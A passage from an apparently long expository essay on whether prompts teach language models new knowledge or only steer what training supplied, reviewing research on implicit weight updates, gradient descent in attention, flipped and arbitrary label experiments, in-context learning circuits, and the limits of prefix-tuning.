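Real layers also add the attention output to the small network's output, so the full theorem needs a second correction, to a vector of constants called the bias. Dherin and colleagues apply both corrections layer by layer. In a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, the corrected model without the context matched the original model with the context to about a millionth.

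Others have brought the result closer to commercial models. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend it to every position in the text and to a more standard layer design. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend it to model families such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral. In one test, they asked Gemma for a Mars weather forecast written as if by a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and used their formulas to change the parameters before each new token. The model's scores for the next token were almost identical to its scores with the request in place.

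### What the equivalence leaves out

Suppose a shop's till multiplies the number of apples by a stored price of 3. Five apples cost 15, and seven cost 21. Five apples would also cost 21 if the price were 4.2. The till still uses a price of 3 for the seven apples and hasn't learned a new one, although the same algebra as before would let us describe the two extra apples as updating the price from 3 to 4.2.

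Innocenti and Achour's version of the formula makes this generality plain, since it gives a rank-one change for any two inputs to the matrix. Dherin and colleagues also note that their account applies to any prompt, including one that contains no task, and to any parameters, including the random ones a network has before training. A network with random parameters has learned nothing and will produce nonsense from any prompt, but its response to the prompt still counts as a weight update. The equivalence alone therefore can't show that a model has learned something.

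It also describes a calculation that a model does not perform in ordinary use, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". Calculating the update requires the prompt it is meant to replace. Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the full prompt and record the activations in every layer, then calculate parameters that reproduce them.

Another difference from fine-tuning is that U depends on the token being processed. In the worked example, suppose the vector at another position is (1, −1) without the prompt material, and the prompt shifts it by the same d, to (3, −1). W turns (3, −1) into (5, −3), so W + U should turn (1, −1) into (5, −3) as well. Instead it gives (1, −3), which is what W gives without the prompt. The U that reproduced the prompt's effect on the first token therefore has no effect on this one. Fine-tuning makes one change to the parameters that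 applies to every question, whereas the equivalence needs a new change for every token.

Dherin and colleagues accept most of this and argue that the interesting question is which updates a trained model's prompts correspond to. They took two copies of a model trained on straight-line relationships, gave one a set of examples as a prompt, and fine-tuned the other on the same examples. Prediction error fell in similar ways in both, and the implicit updates from the prompt pointed in much the same direction as the real updates from fine-tuning. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design, the implicit updates did not converge as the prompt grew longer. These results are evidence about learning, because the experiments could have come out differently. But the models were trained on one narrow type of problem, and the results don't show that the same match exists in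 a model trained on ordinary text.

A more demanding test is whether one fixed change to the parameters can replace a prompt across many questions. Mazzawi and colleagues ran Gemma 3 1B on a set of examples with and without an instruction and recorded the differences in each layer. They then fitted a single parameter change to match all of these differences as closely as possible, and removed the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

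| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Changed parameters, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Invented dictionary, 16 entries | 100 | 98 |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The dictionary results matter most here. After the change, the model's parameters held invented pairings that had not come from training, and the usual reasons for saying a model knows a fact from training would seem to apply to them. Yet the unchanged model used the same pairings more accurately when they were in its prompt. It would therefore be odd to say that a model knows the pairings when they are in its parameters but not when they are in its prompt.

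Proponents of the steering view can answer that the changed parameters held very little knowledge. Accuracy dropped sharply when Mazzawi and colleagues worded the questions differently from the examples they had used to calculate the change, which looks more like memorised responses than knowledge of the pairings. The poor score on capitals also shows how rough the method is, since the model already had many of those facts and the change only had to make it produce them. The experiment shows that some of what a prompt contributes can be moved into the parameters, but it is weak evidence that reading a prompt and changing the parameters are the same process.

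### Gradient descent inside the prompt

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) predates this equivalence and makes a stronger claim. It proposes that as a transformer reads, it can train a small temporary model in its activations by gradient descent, while its own parameters stay fixed. Gradient descent is the usual method of training a neural network. It measures the error on some examples, then makes the small change to the parameters that would reduce that error fastest.

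They worked with a simplified form of attention that leaves out softmax, so that each token's weight is just the match between its key and the current query. Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers, x and y, and the temporary model is y = wx, with w starting at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w to (η/N) Σ y·x, where η is the size of the step and the sum runs over the pairs in the prompt. The prediction for a new input q is then

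(η/N) Σ y·(x·q)

Simplified attention computes the same thing if the keys are the x values, the values are the y values and the query is q. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new input of 3, both calculations give 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, the right answer for a rule that doubles its input.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of this kind on random problems of the same type, and its learned parameters matched their construction. This is stronger evidence than the algebra, because training could have produced a different solution. They still expected the construction to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full-scale models.

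Dherin and colleagues' later work also rewrites its successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written that way. By contrast, the steps in von Oswald's construction reduce a particular error, the gap between the temporary model's predictions and the answers in the prompt. A network with random parameters would almost certainly not reduce that error.

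Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued against extending the result from these small models to real language models. The small models were trained only on the type of problem that later appeared in their prompts, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. At the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the construction would also need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are not nearly that sparse. Finally, gradient descent on a whole set of examples at once gives the same result in any order, but in-context learning depends heavily on the order of the demonstrations. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time also depends on their order, which weakens this last argument. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

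Researchers disagree about which procedure transformers learn, even for straight-line problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, a faster kind of optimisation that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) draw a newer analogy in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, comparing a model's reading of its earlier attempts and their scores in a prompt to a step of reinforcement learning. They say the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

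The supply view requires only that a model with fixed parameters can work out from the prompt a rule that those parameters did not already contain, whatever procedure it uses. A steering theorist will reply that these models learned about all straight-line rules in training and that the prompt merely picks one out. Experiments on demonstrations test whether ordinary language models do more than this.

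### What a prompt leaves in the activations

If a running model has knowledge that the trained model lacks, some trace of that knowledge should exist while the model runs. The trace can be the activations or the keys and values that software stores for each token, but not the matrix U, because the computer never calculates it.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, looked for a learning algorithm in transformers they had trained on linear regression problems. In their main setup, each prompt contained up to 40 examples generated from a linear rule whose eight coefficients were drawn at random for that prompt. The model's predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such a rule, and matched those of a single step of gradient descent much less well. They could also recover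 the coefficients from activations in the later layers.

Those numbers were drawn at random for each prompt, so they were not in the parameters. They were not written in the prompt either, which contained only inputs and outputs. The model had computed them and held them in its activations, which is more than copying the prompt. But Akyürek and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as preliminary. Recovering a quantity from activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it to produce its answer, and a small transformer trained only on equations is very different from a language model reading a news report.

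The mathematics of attention gives another reason to take the idea seriously. In simplified attention without softmax, a stretch of prompt affects later tokens exactly as if their queries were multiplied by a single matrix. That matrix is the sum of each prompt token's value, written as a column, times its key, written as a row. Suppose one fact in a prompt has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), and another has the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 1). The matrix then has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and it stores both facts, since multiplying it by the query (1, 0) returns the first value, (0, 1), and multiplying it by the query (0, 1) returns the second, (1, 1).

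Unlike U, this matrix does not depend on the question, so it is a much better candidate for something the prompt has stored. Von Oswald and colleagues connect it with fast weights, an idea from the early 1990s in which slowly learned parameters control a second set of weights that change with each input. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) similarly distinguishes static transformations, which training fixes, from dynamic ones, which the model generates as it runs. Standard attention cannot be reduced to one matrix because it uses softmax, but its stored keys and values serve a similar purpose.

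### Which model is the knower?

A trained model is a file of numbers. It can't answer a question until someone runs it on a prompt, so every test of what a model knows, even whether it knows the capital of Japan, is a test of a running model. Somebody who says that only the trained model can have knowledge still has to detect that knowledge through the behaviour of running models. In a single conversation, a correct answer about the harbour master, which comes from the prompt, looks no different from a correct answer about Tokyo, which comes from training.

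Across conversations, the trained model can produce "Tokyo" in reply to thousands of differently worded prompts that don't mention it, but it can produce "Oswin Tarrel" only when the prompt supplies the name. *Nested Learning* compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. On its account, a model can't acquire new knowledge or skills from its context unless the information is still in short-term memory. The supply view relies on this exception. We would normally say that a man with this condition knows his doctor's name for the few minutes he can remember it, and his forgetting it later wouldn't change our minds. If the comparison holds, we can't deny that a running model has knowledge just because it has it only briefly.

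Defenders of the steering view can object that the running model includes its own input, so saying it has the information in a news report it was given is trivially true, just as a calculator "contains" the number on its display. This objection has some force in Case B, where the answer is a phrase from the prompt, but less for the rules that Akyürek and colleagues recovered, because those were not in the input and arose only when the model processed it.

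A well-known argument in philosophy suggests that the input could still count as part of what the model knows. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook. They don't extend this to every written source, since their case relies on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily, and trusting it automatically.

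A prompt meets the first two of these conditions fairly well. Every token in it is available at every step, and attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones without a separate decision to look anything up. Whether it meets the trust condition is less certain, since a model may follow its training when a prompt contradicts it. Clark and Chalmers also suggest, more tentatively, that it might matter that Otto accepted each entry in the past. Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas someone else usually writes a model's prompt. The argument also assumes that Otto already has a mind to extend, so someone who doubts that a trained model knows anything can accept the argument and still deny that the model knows what is in its prompt.

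Many current systems resemble Otto more closely than a bare model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model, one that can take actions as well as write text, as a language model plus a harness. The harness is code that builds the prompts, keeps track of the task and calls other programs. Suppose it saves the harbour master's name to a file and copies the file into every later prompt. The name then remains available after the conversation ends, though the parameters haven't changed. If the knower is the model and harness together, it has known the name since the harness saved it. If the knower is the running model, a new knower learns the name at the start of every conversation. If the knower is the trained model, it never learns the name.

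## Do examples in a prompt teach a task or identify one already learned?

In the squares example, a model could give the right answer either by learning the rule from the prompt or by recognising it from training. Correctly labelled demonstrations of any familiar task leave the same ambiguity.

Experimenters can separate task learning from task recognition by changing the labels in the examples. A model can recognize a task even when the labels are wrong, if the prompt still identifies the task, but task learning depends on which input has which label.

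### One prompt with four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt contains four restaurant reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with the unlabelled review "the pudding was a delight". The table lists four ways to label the reviews and the answer each process would produce in each case if it worked perfectly and alone.

| | True | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the soup was wonderful | positive | negative | negative | vark |
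| we waited an hour for cold chips | negative | negative | positive | plim |
| our waiter was charming | positive | positive | negative | vark |
| the fish tasted off | negative | positive | positive | plim |
| **Answer from task recognition** | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| **Answer from task learning** | positive | a guess | negative | vark |

When the examples in a prompt have true labels, a model gives the same answers whether it learns the task from them or recognizes a task it already knows. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, but the words "positive" and "negative" still identify the task. If the labels are flipped, learning from the examples leads to the flipped answer, while recognizing the task leads to the original one. If the labels are arbitrary words such as "vark" and "plim", a model can't choose between them just by recognizing the task.

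The strictest steering view is that examples only ever help a model recognize a task it has already learned. The supply view requires only that examples sometimes teach a new task. One clear case of a model learning a new task this way would therefore refute the strictest steering view, but an experiment in which a model relies on recognition is weak evidence against the supply view.

A model can succeed with arbitrary labels without learning the whole task from the prompt, however, because it may have learned to distinguish praise from complaint in training. The demonstrations then only have to show which label means praise and which means complaint. If the experimenter assigns the two labels by tossing a coin, the prompt supplies one bit of information.

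### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six models, including GPT-3, that ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstrations with correct labels improved the models' scores. Replacing those labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

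They then tested which other parts of the demonstrations mattered. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Removing the labels, so that the prompt no longer paired inputs with labels, eliminated most or all of the benefit. The demonstrations therefore helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were available and how to set them out.

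Min and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the connection between inputs and labels in the examples. They say the models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the inputs, the possible labels and the format. The first conclusion agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location, though Min and colleagues still think demonstrations are the clearest way to indicate a task.

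Some effects were much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a set of financial news sentences. In classification, it also lost nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. In a reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Kim, Yoo and colleagues used reversed labels and found substantially lower performance in classification, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. To measure the effect of random labels, Min and colleagues drew labels at random, while Kim, Yoo and colleagues estimated the effect from their results with reversed labels.

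Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model can learn a mapping from inputs to labels, because they don't contain one. A good score shows that the model doesn't need the prompt to supply a mapping when the task is familiar. Testing whether it can use one requires labels that follow a consistent rule that conflicts with training or is absent from it.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on five model families from OpenAI and Google. The seven tasks included judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, usually with 16 demonstrations per label. In the flipped test they scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50 per cent.

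Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the demonstrations were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3 per cent with no labels flipped to 22.5 per cent with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7 per cent, so the drop was about 84 per cent of a full reversal. Recognition of a task already learned can't alone explain that result, because the demonstrations shifted the model's answers toward the new rule.

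Wei and colleagues then replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy compared with ordinary labels, while small ones lost much more. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. The largest models could also do linear classification, in which the input is a list of numbers and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. This is closer to the harder test Case C called for, because the rule is not a familiar distinction such as praise and complaint.

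The researchers called both abilities emergent, meaning that only large enough models have them. But size can't fully explain them, since accuracy with flipped labels fell only to chance for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but as low as 31 per cent for PaLM. Instruction tuning, or further training on written instructions, improved PaLM's accuracy with arbitrary labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but no instruction-tuned version fell below chance with flipped labels. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from examples and recognition of tasks already learned, but strengthens recognition more. The effect may depend on the training method, because text-davinci-002, which did fall below chance, also belongs to an instruction-tuned family.

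Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT on a wide range of classification datasets. Recognition alone gave better-than-trivial performance, but it did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence, because a model could score well with random labels by recognizing the task and still learn from consistent labels.

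Learning a task from examples and recognizing one already learned may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two processes compete during training, and that more competition went with worse in-context learning. Training also leaves models with preferences that demonstrations don't easily remove. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of demonstrations tested.

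None of these results refutes the Bayesian account, in which a flipped labeling scheme can be a hypothesis with a low prior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adaptation to flipped and unrelated labels is consistent with this account. Experiments that record only answers can't show how the model processes a demonstration before answering, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out.

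### A memory written at the labels

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with three to four billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) handle arbitrary labels. A circuit here is a set of model parts, mostly attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The prompts contained short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label.

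Suppose the prompt includes the labelled review "the soup was wonderful -> vark". When the model processes "vark", about twenty attention heads in its middle layers attend to the review and add its class, praise, to the activations at the label. Those activations then contain both the label and the review's class. Later heads use the class as an attention key and the label as its value, so the labelled examples form a small lookup table.

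At the arrow after the final review, the model also classifies "the pudding was a delight" as praise. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this class with the keys stored at the labels. They attend more to the labels whose keys match and copy their values, which raises the probability of "vark". About two dozen other heads lower the probability of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

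The readers also have to avoid copying labels from ordinary text. Softmax weights must add up to one, and in these models much of the attention that isn't on the labels goes to the first position in the prompt. A signal that some label has appeared more than once lowers the first position's score, which leaves more attention for the labels.

For example, suppose two labels match the query and score 2 each, two others score 0, and the first position scores 4. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, softmax puts about 21 per cent of the attention on the two matching labels. If the signal lowers the first position's score to 1, their share rises to about 76 per cent. In three Qwen readers that Gao and Gao measured, the signal lowered the first position's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65.

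### Testing the circuit by intervention

To test whether the models use the information stored at the labels, Gao and Gao ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in one way, and copied selected activations from one run into the other. They measured the effect on the margin, the logarithm of how many times more probable the right label is than the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times more probable.

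One test swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reversed the right answer. Copying only the values at the labels, in nine of Qwen's upper layers, reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. Another test kept the labels and replaced one review with a review of the opposite class, which lowered the margin by 2.87. Copying only the keys at the labels reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing the review with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08. These results are strong because each intervention changed the answer through the part of the mechanism that the account predicts.

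Copying the keys and values at every layer would have been far less informative, because Gao and Gao prove that doing so must reproduce the effect of exchanging the labels in any transformer, even one with random parameters.

Turning off twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, though no single reader was necessary. Turning off twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao also kept the heads in their circuit and replaced every other head's output at the final arrow with either an average or that head's output on another prompt. Their first full circuit, with 79 heads, kept about 60 per cent of Qwen's margin. After they screened more heads and expanded the circuit to 189, it did better than the whole model on arbitrary labels. Because this test left the rest of the prompt untouched, it supports their account of how the model reads the memory but not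 their account of how the model writes it.

The circuit changes how to interpret the results on model size. Gao and Gao tested models on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped the labels. Half the sum of the margins from the two tests measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half their difference measures the influence of the words' meanings. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen, the margin was 5.40 with the original labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones, so the demonstrations contributed about 2.87 and the meanings about 2.52.

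| Qwen3 model size (billions of parameters) | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The smallest model already has readers and a working repeat signal. As models grow, both influences get stronger, but the influence of the demonstrations grows more. At least in this family of models, the ability that Wei and colleagues saw as appearing at a certain size may therefore be a change in the balance between two influences that are present at every size.

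The account covers only prompts with short sentences, mostly two labels at a time, and at most twelve demonstrations. It doesn't cover written instructions or long documents. A formula that Gao and Gao fitted on twelve demonstrations failed to predict how readers would divide their attention among eighteen. They also don't know the source of about half of Qwen's repeat signal. In Qwen, turning off the heads that detect repeated labels lowered the margin on prompts with repeats, but it did not have the predicted effect on answers in the other two models.

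One of Gao and Gao's findings favours the steering view. The models never learned to use labels that depended on the third letter of a word, or on whether some property of the word was odd or even, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao could not find these distinctions in the activations at the final arrow with a simple linear test. When they wrote a suitable key into the activations by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The rest of the circuit could evidently use such a distinction, but the demonstrations had not created one. Gao and Gao say the general link between what a model represents and what it can learn from a prompt is correlational.

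### How demonstrations identify a familiar task

In the earlier experiment with GPT-J, adding a function vector made the model name a country's capital although nothing in the text asked for it. Certain attention heads assemble this vector, a compact summary of a task, at the end of the prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang, Yiwei Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how individual examples contribute to such vectors, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

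To get a vector for each demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the sum to the activations for a prompt without demonstrations had most of the effect of the whole-prompt vector. Each demonstration seems to contribute its own version of the task, and the model seems to add these versions together.

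The weights depend on how clearly a demonstration identifies the task. If the task is to turn verbs into the past tense, "put" followed by "put" could also mean copying the word, while "sing" followed by "sang" could not. In one test, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, those three received 32 per cent of the attention that the relevant heads gave to the demonstrations. When the model ran normally, they received 61 per cent. Most of the improvement in the function vector came from this change in attention, and changes in the values had less consistent effects.

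This closely resembles task recognition. The weights favour examples that distinguish one known task from another, and the vector can produce answers that do not appear in the demonstrations, such as the capital of Mongolia. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this may also help explain why random labels did so little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues, since adding up many examples could average out some of the noise.

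In Gao and Gao's circuit, by contrast, readers locate examples of the same class as the query, and the answer is a label that had to come from the prompt. The first mechanism uses demonstrations to identify a familiar operation, while this one retrieves a new pairing from them. The two mechanisms may be less distinct in practice, because Gao and Gao regard the signal representing the query's class as the same kind of object as a function vector. In addition, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied only simple, discrete tasks.

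Describing a process as retrieval doesn't settle whether it is learning. Gao and Gao describe what they found as retrieval, with no step that resembles fitting a rule by gradient descent. But Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent in simplified attention, as constructed by von Oswald and colleagues, is also a lookup based on similarity.

### If training supplied the procedure

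A defender of the steering view can accept all this evidence and reply that the pairing of "vark" with praise is new, but the model learned how to store and retrieve such pairings during training.

The factual part of the reply is right. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes training as the outer loop of in-context learning and the model's adaptation to its prompt as the inner loop. Gao and Gao could observe the outer loop in OLMo-2 because its developers released versions saved at different stages of training. The seven-billion-parameter model could already copy a repeated label in the earliest saved version, but it began to match labels by class only later, by about 630 billion tokens of training, and the one-billion-parameter model never did.

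They also trained very small transformers from scratch on prompts whose labels they redrew at random each time. The parameters could not store the pairings of inputs and labels in advance, but the models learned a general way to use them. The details of that method depended on what training rewarded. A repeat signal appeared only when the researchers made retrieval useless on prompts without repeated labels. In that setting, four of the five training runs learned the task, and the signal appeared in all four.

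A system can still learn from examples when it has the learning procedure in advance. In fine-tuning, programmers write the optimisation procedure before training starts, but the model still learns from the examples. A child who learns a new word from two examples already had some way of learning words. If the examples had to supply the learning procedure too, almost nothing would count as learning.

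Formal definitions don't support the reply either. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but that experiments are needed to characterize it. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, an AI education site, the argument uses the theory of probably approximately correct learning, and the experiments covered four models, nine families of formal tasks and up to 100 demonstrations. Accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations.

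Under this theory, a learner succeeds if it is very likely to reach a low error given enough examples. Suppose it chooses from a list of H rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. To have a 95 per cent chance of an error below 10 per cent, it needs at most about (ln H + 3)/0.1 examples. That is about 37 for two rules, 99 for a thousand and 168 for a million. The formula has no threshold at which choosing from a list becomes learning. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, use the same kind of theory and conclude that, in their setting, a model given a prompt is more identifying a task than learning it. Their proof assumes that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, so their conclusion depends partly on that assumption.

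A more specific, testable version of the reply holds that a prompt can attach new labels to distinctions the model already represents but can't create a new distinction. The failures with third letters support this version. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also supports it, reporting evidence that models may fail on mappings outside the family of tasks seen in training and select a familiar mechanism instead. The success of large models at linear classification counts against it, though a model could do fairly well there by copying the labels of similar lists of numbers.

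A better experiment would draw a rule at random from a very large family, check that the model's activations don't already separate the two classes, and then test the model on inputs unlike any of the demonstrations. If accuracy still rose with the number of demonstrations, the model would have learned to distinguish the classes as well as how to label them. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) similarly reserves the phrase "real learning" for inferring functions from a continuous or combinatorial class, rather than choosing from a fixed set of trained skills.

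No experiment of this kind could refute the general version of the reply, because "learning from the prompt" and "running a trained procedure for learning from prompts" describe the same process, with the same behavior and activations. Experiments can still compare what that process achieves with what fine-tuning achieves. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) puts both on one scale by measuring how much a set of examples shortens the code needed to describe further data. For example, if demonstrations raise the probability of a correct label from 0.5 to 0.9, the code for that label becomes about 0.85 bits shorter. Fine-tuning that raised the probability by the same amount would shorten the code equally. Someone who counts only fine-tuning as learning therefore has to distinguish the two by something other than the improvement, such as how long it lasts or how widely the model can use it.

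## Are there tasks that no prompt can make a fixed model perform?

If fine-tuning could teach a model a task that no prompt could get it to perform, the steering view would have a clear way to distinguish fine-tuning from prompting. Some algebra and several small experiments suggest that such tasks exist, but other proofs show that a single fixed model can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Both sets of results seem to be correct, but they cover different models, kinds of prompt and tasks, so it isn't obvious which of them apply to a trained language model.

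### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

A model normally looks up a vector for each token in a prompt, but researchers can instead feed in their own vectors, which needn't match any token. They usually find these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them to make the desired outputs more probable while the model's parameters stay fixed. The resulting vectors are called a soft prompt, while an ordinary prompt made of tokens is called a hard prompt. Prefix-tuning also sets the vectors at those positions in every later layer.

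Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, rank hard prompts (the kind people type), soft prompts and prefixes by power. A soft prompt can reproduce the effect of any hard prompt, and a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, but the reverse is not true in either case. So if no prefix can make a model perform a task, no hard prompt can either.

A soft prompt can select among far more behaviors than a hard prompt of the same length. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and every question and every answer is one token long. There are ten billion ways to assign answers to the ten questions, and a hard prompt of one token can select at most ten of them. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the ten billion. The vector is a lookup table, with one number per question that encodes the answer. This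 count limits only short hard prompts, because ten ordinary tokens are also enough to list ten answers.

### How a prefix changes attention

Petrov and colleagues then examined how a prefix affects the way a model processes the text that follows it, which they call the content. If three content tokens contribute 5, 3 and 2 to the sum that softmax divides by, the sum is 10 and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

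A prefix adds its own term to the sum, but as long as the content vectors are unchanged, their scores are unchanged, so the 5, the 3 and the 2 stay the same. If the prefix contributes 6.67, the sum becomes 16.67 and the prefix takes 0.4 of the attention. The content tokens get 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. Each has lost 40% of its weight, so the first still gets two and a half times as much attention as the third. In general, if the prefix takes a share p of the attention, a content token's weight falls from A to A(1 − p). No prefix can change the proportions between the content tokens, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the query and key matrices that produce the scores.

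The same step gives the output of the attention head:

new output = (1 − p) × old output + p × v

Here v is the prefix's value vector, which does not depend on the content. The content affects only the size of p. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can only bias the output in a fixed direction, or in a few directions if the prefix is longer.

This restricts how the model processes the content, but it doesn't keep information out. The term p × v comes entirely from the prefix, and it would carry the name of an invented harbour master into the answer. In a prompt of many tokens, v is a mixture of their values, and the mixture can vary with the question. It varied little for the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained, because the attention on their different positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input. But it does vary in the reader heads that Gao and Gao found, which attend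 to different labels for different queries.

### A model that could not learn to sort backwards

To test whether the restriction matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted 91 per cent of sequences perfectly. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, fine-tuning all the parameters brought it to 85 per cent, while prefix-tuning scored zero in all ten runs. The model's one head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not change that order.

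A second model, with four attention heads, was trained on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector could make it do any one of the four with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy. A prefix could now produce descending order because one of the heads had learned in training to attend to larger digits first.

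Their third model had 40 layers and was trained on the same four tasks. With a prefix of twelve vectors, it learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, a combination absent from its training, and got 93 per cent right. It got only 1 per cent right on a counting task, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. On a smaller model trained in the same way, a prefix scored zero on the counting task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adds a simple correction to some of the model's matrices, reached 92 per cent while adjusting exactly as many numbers, so the size of the prefix was not the obstacle.

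The sorting result is solid because the algebra explains the failure. The counting result is less solid because the algebra doesn't rule out a working prefix in a model with several layers, and the experiment shows only that gradient descent failed to find one.

### Why deeper layers complicate the result

The algebra holds only if the content vectors are the same with and without the prefix. This is true in the first layer, where they come straight from the lookup table, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed on Meta's LLaMA that a prefix left the proportions there unchanged. From the second layer on, the content vectors differ because the first layer has mixed some of v into all of them, and more into some than into others.

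Petrov and colleagues analyzed two attention layers with nothing between them. The score between two content tokens becomes a sum of four parts. One is independent of both tokens' content, one depends on the first token's content, one depends on the second's, and the last is the original score scaled down. A prefix can therefore increase the attention one token gets from the others. Raising the third token's score by 1 would change the proportions from 5 : 3 : 2 to about 5 : 3 : 5.4, giving the third token the most attention. Unlike fine-tuning, a prefix still can't change the rule that combines two tokens' contents into a score.

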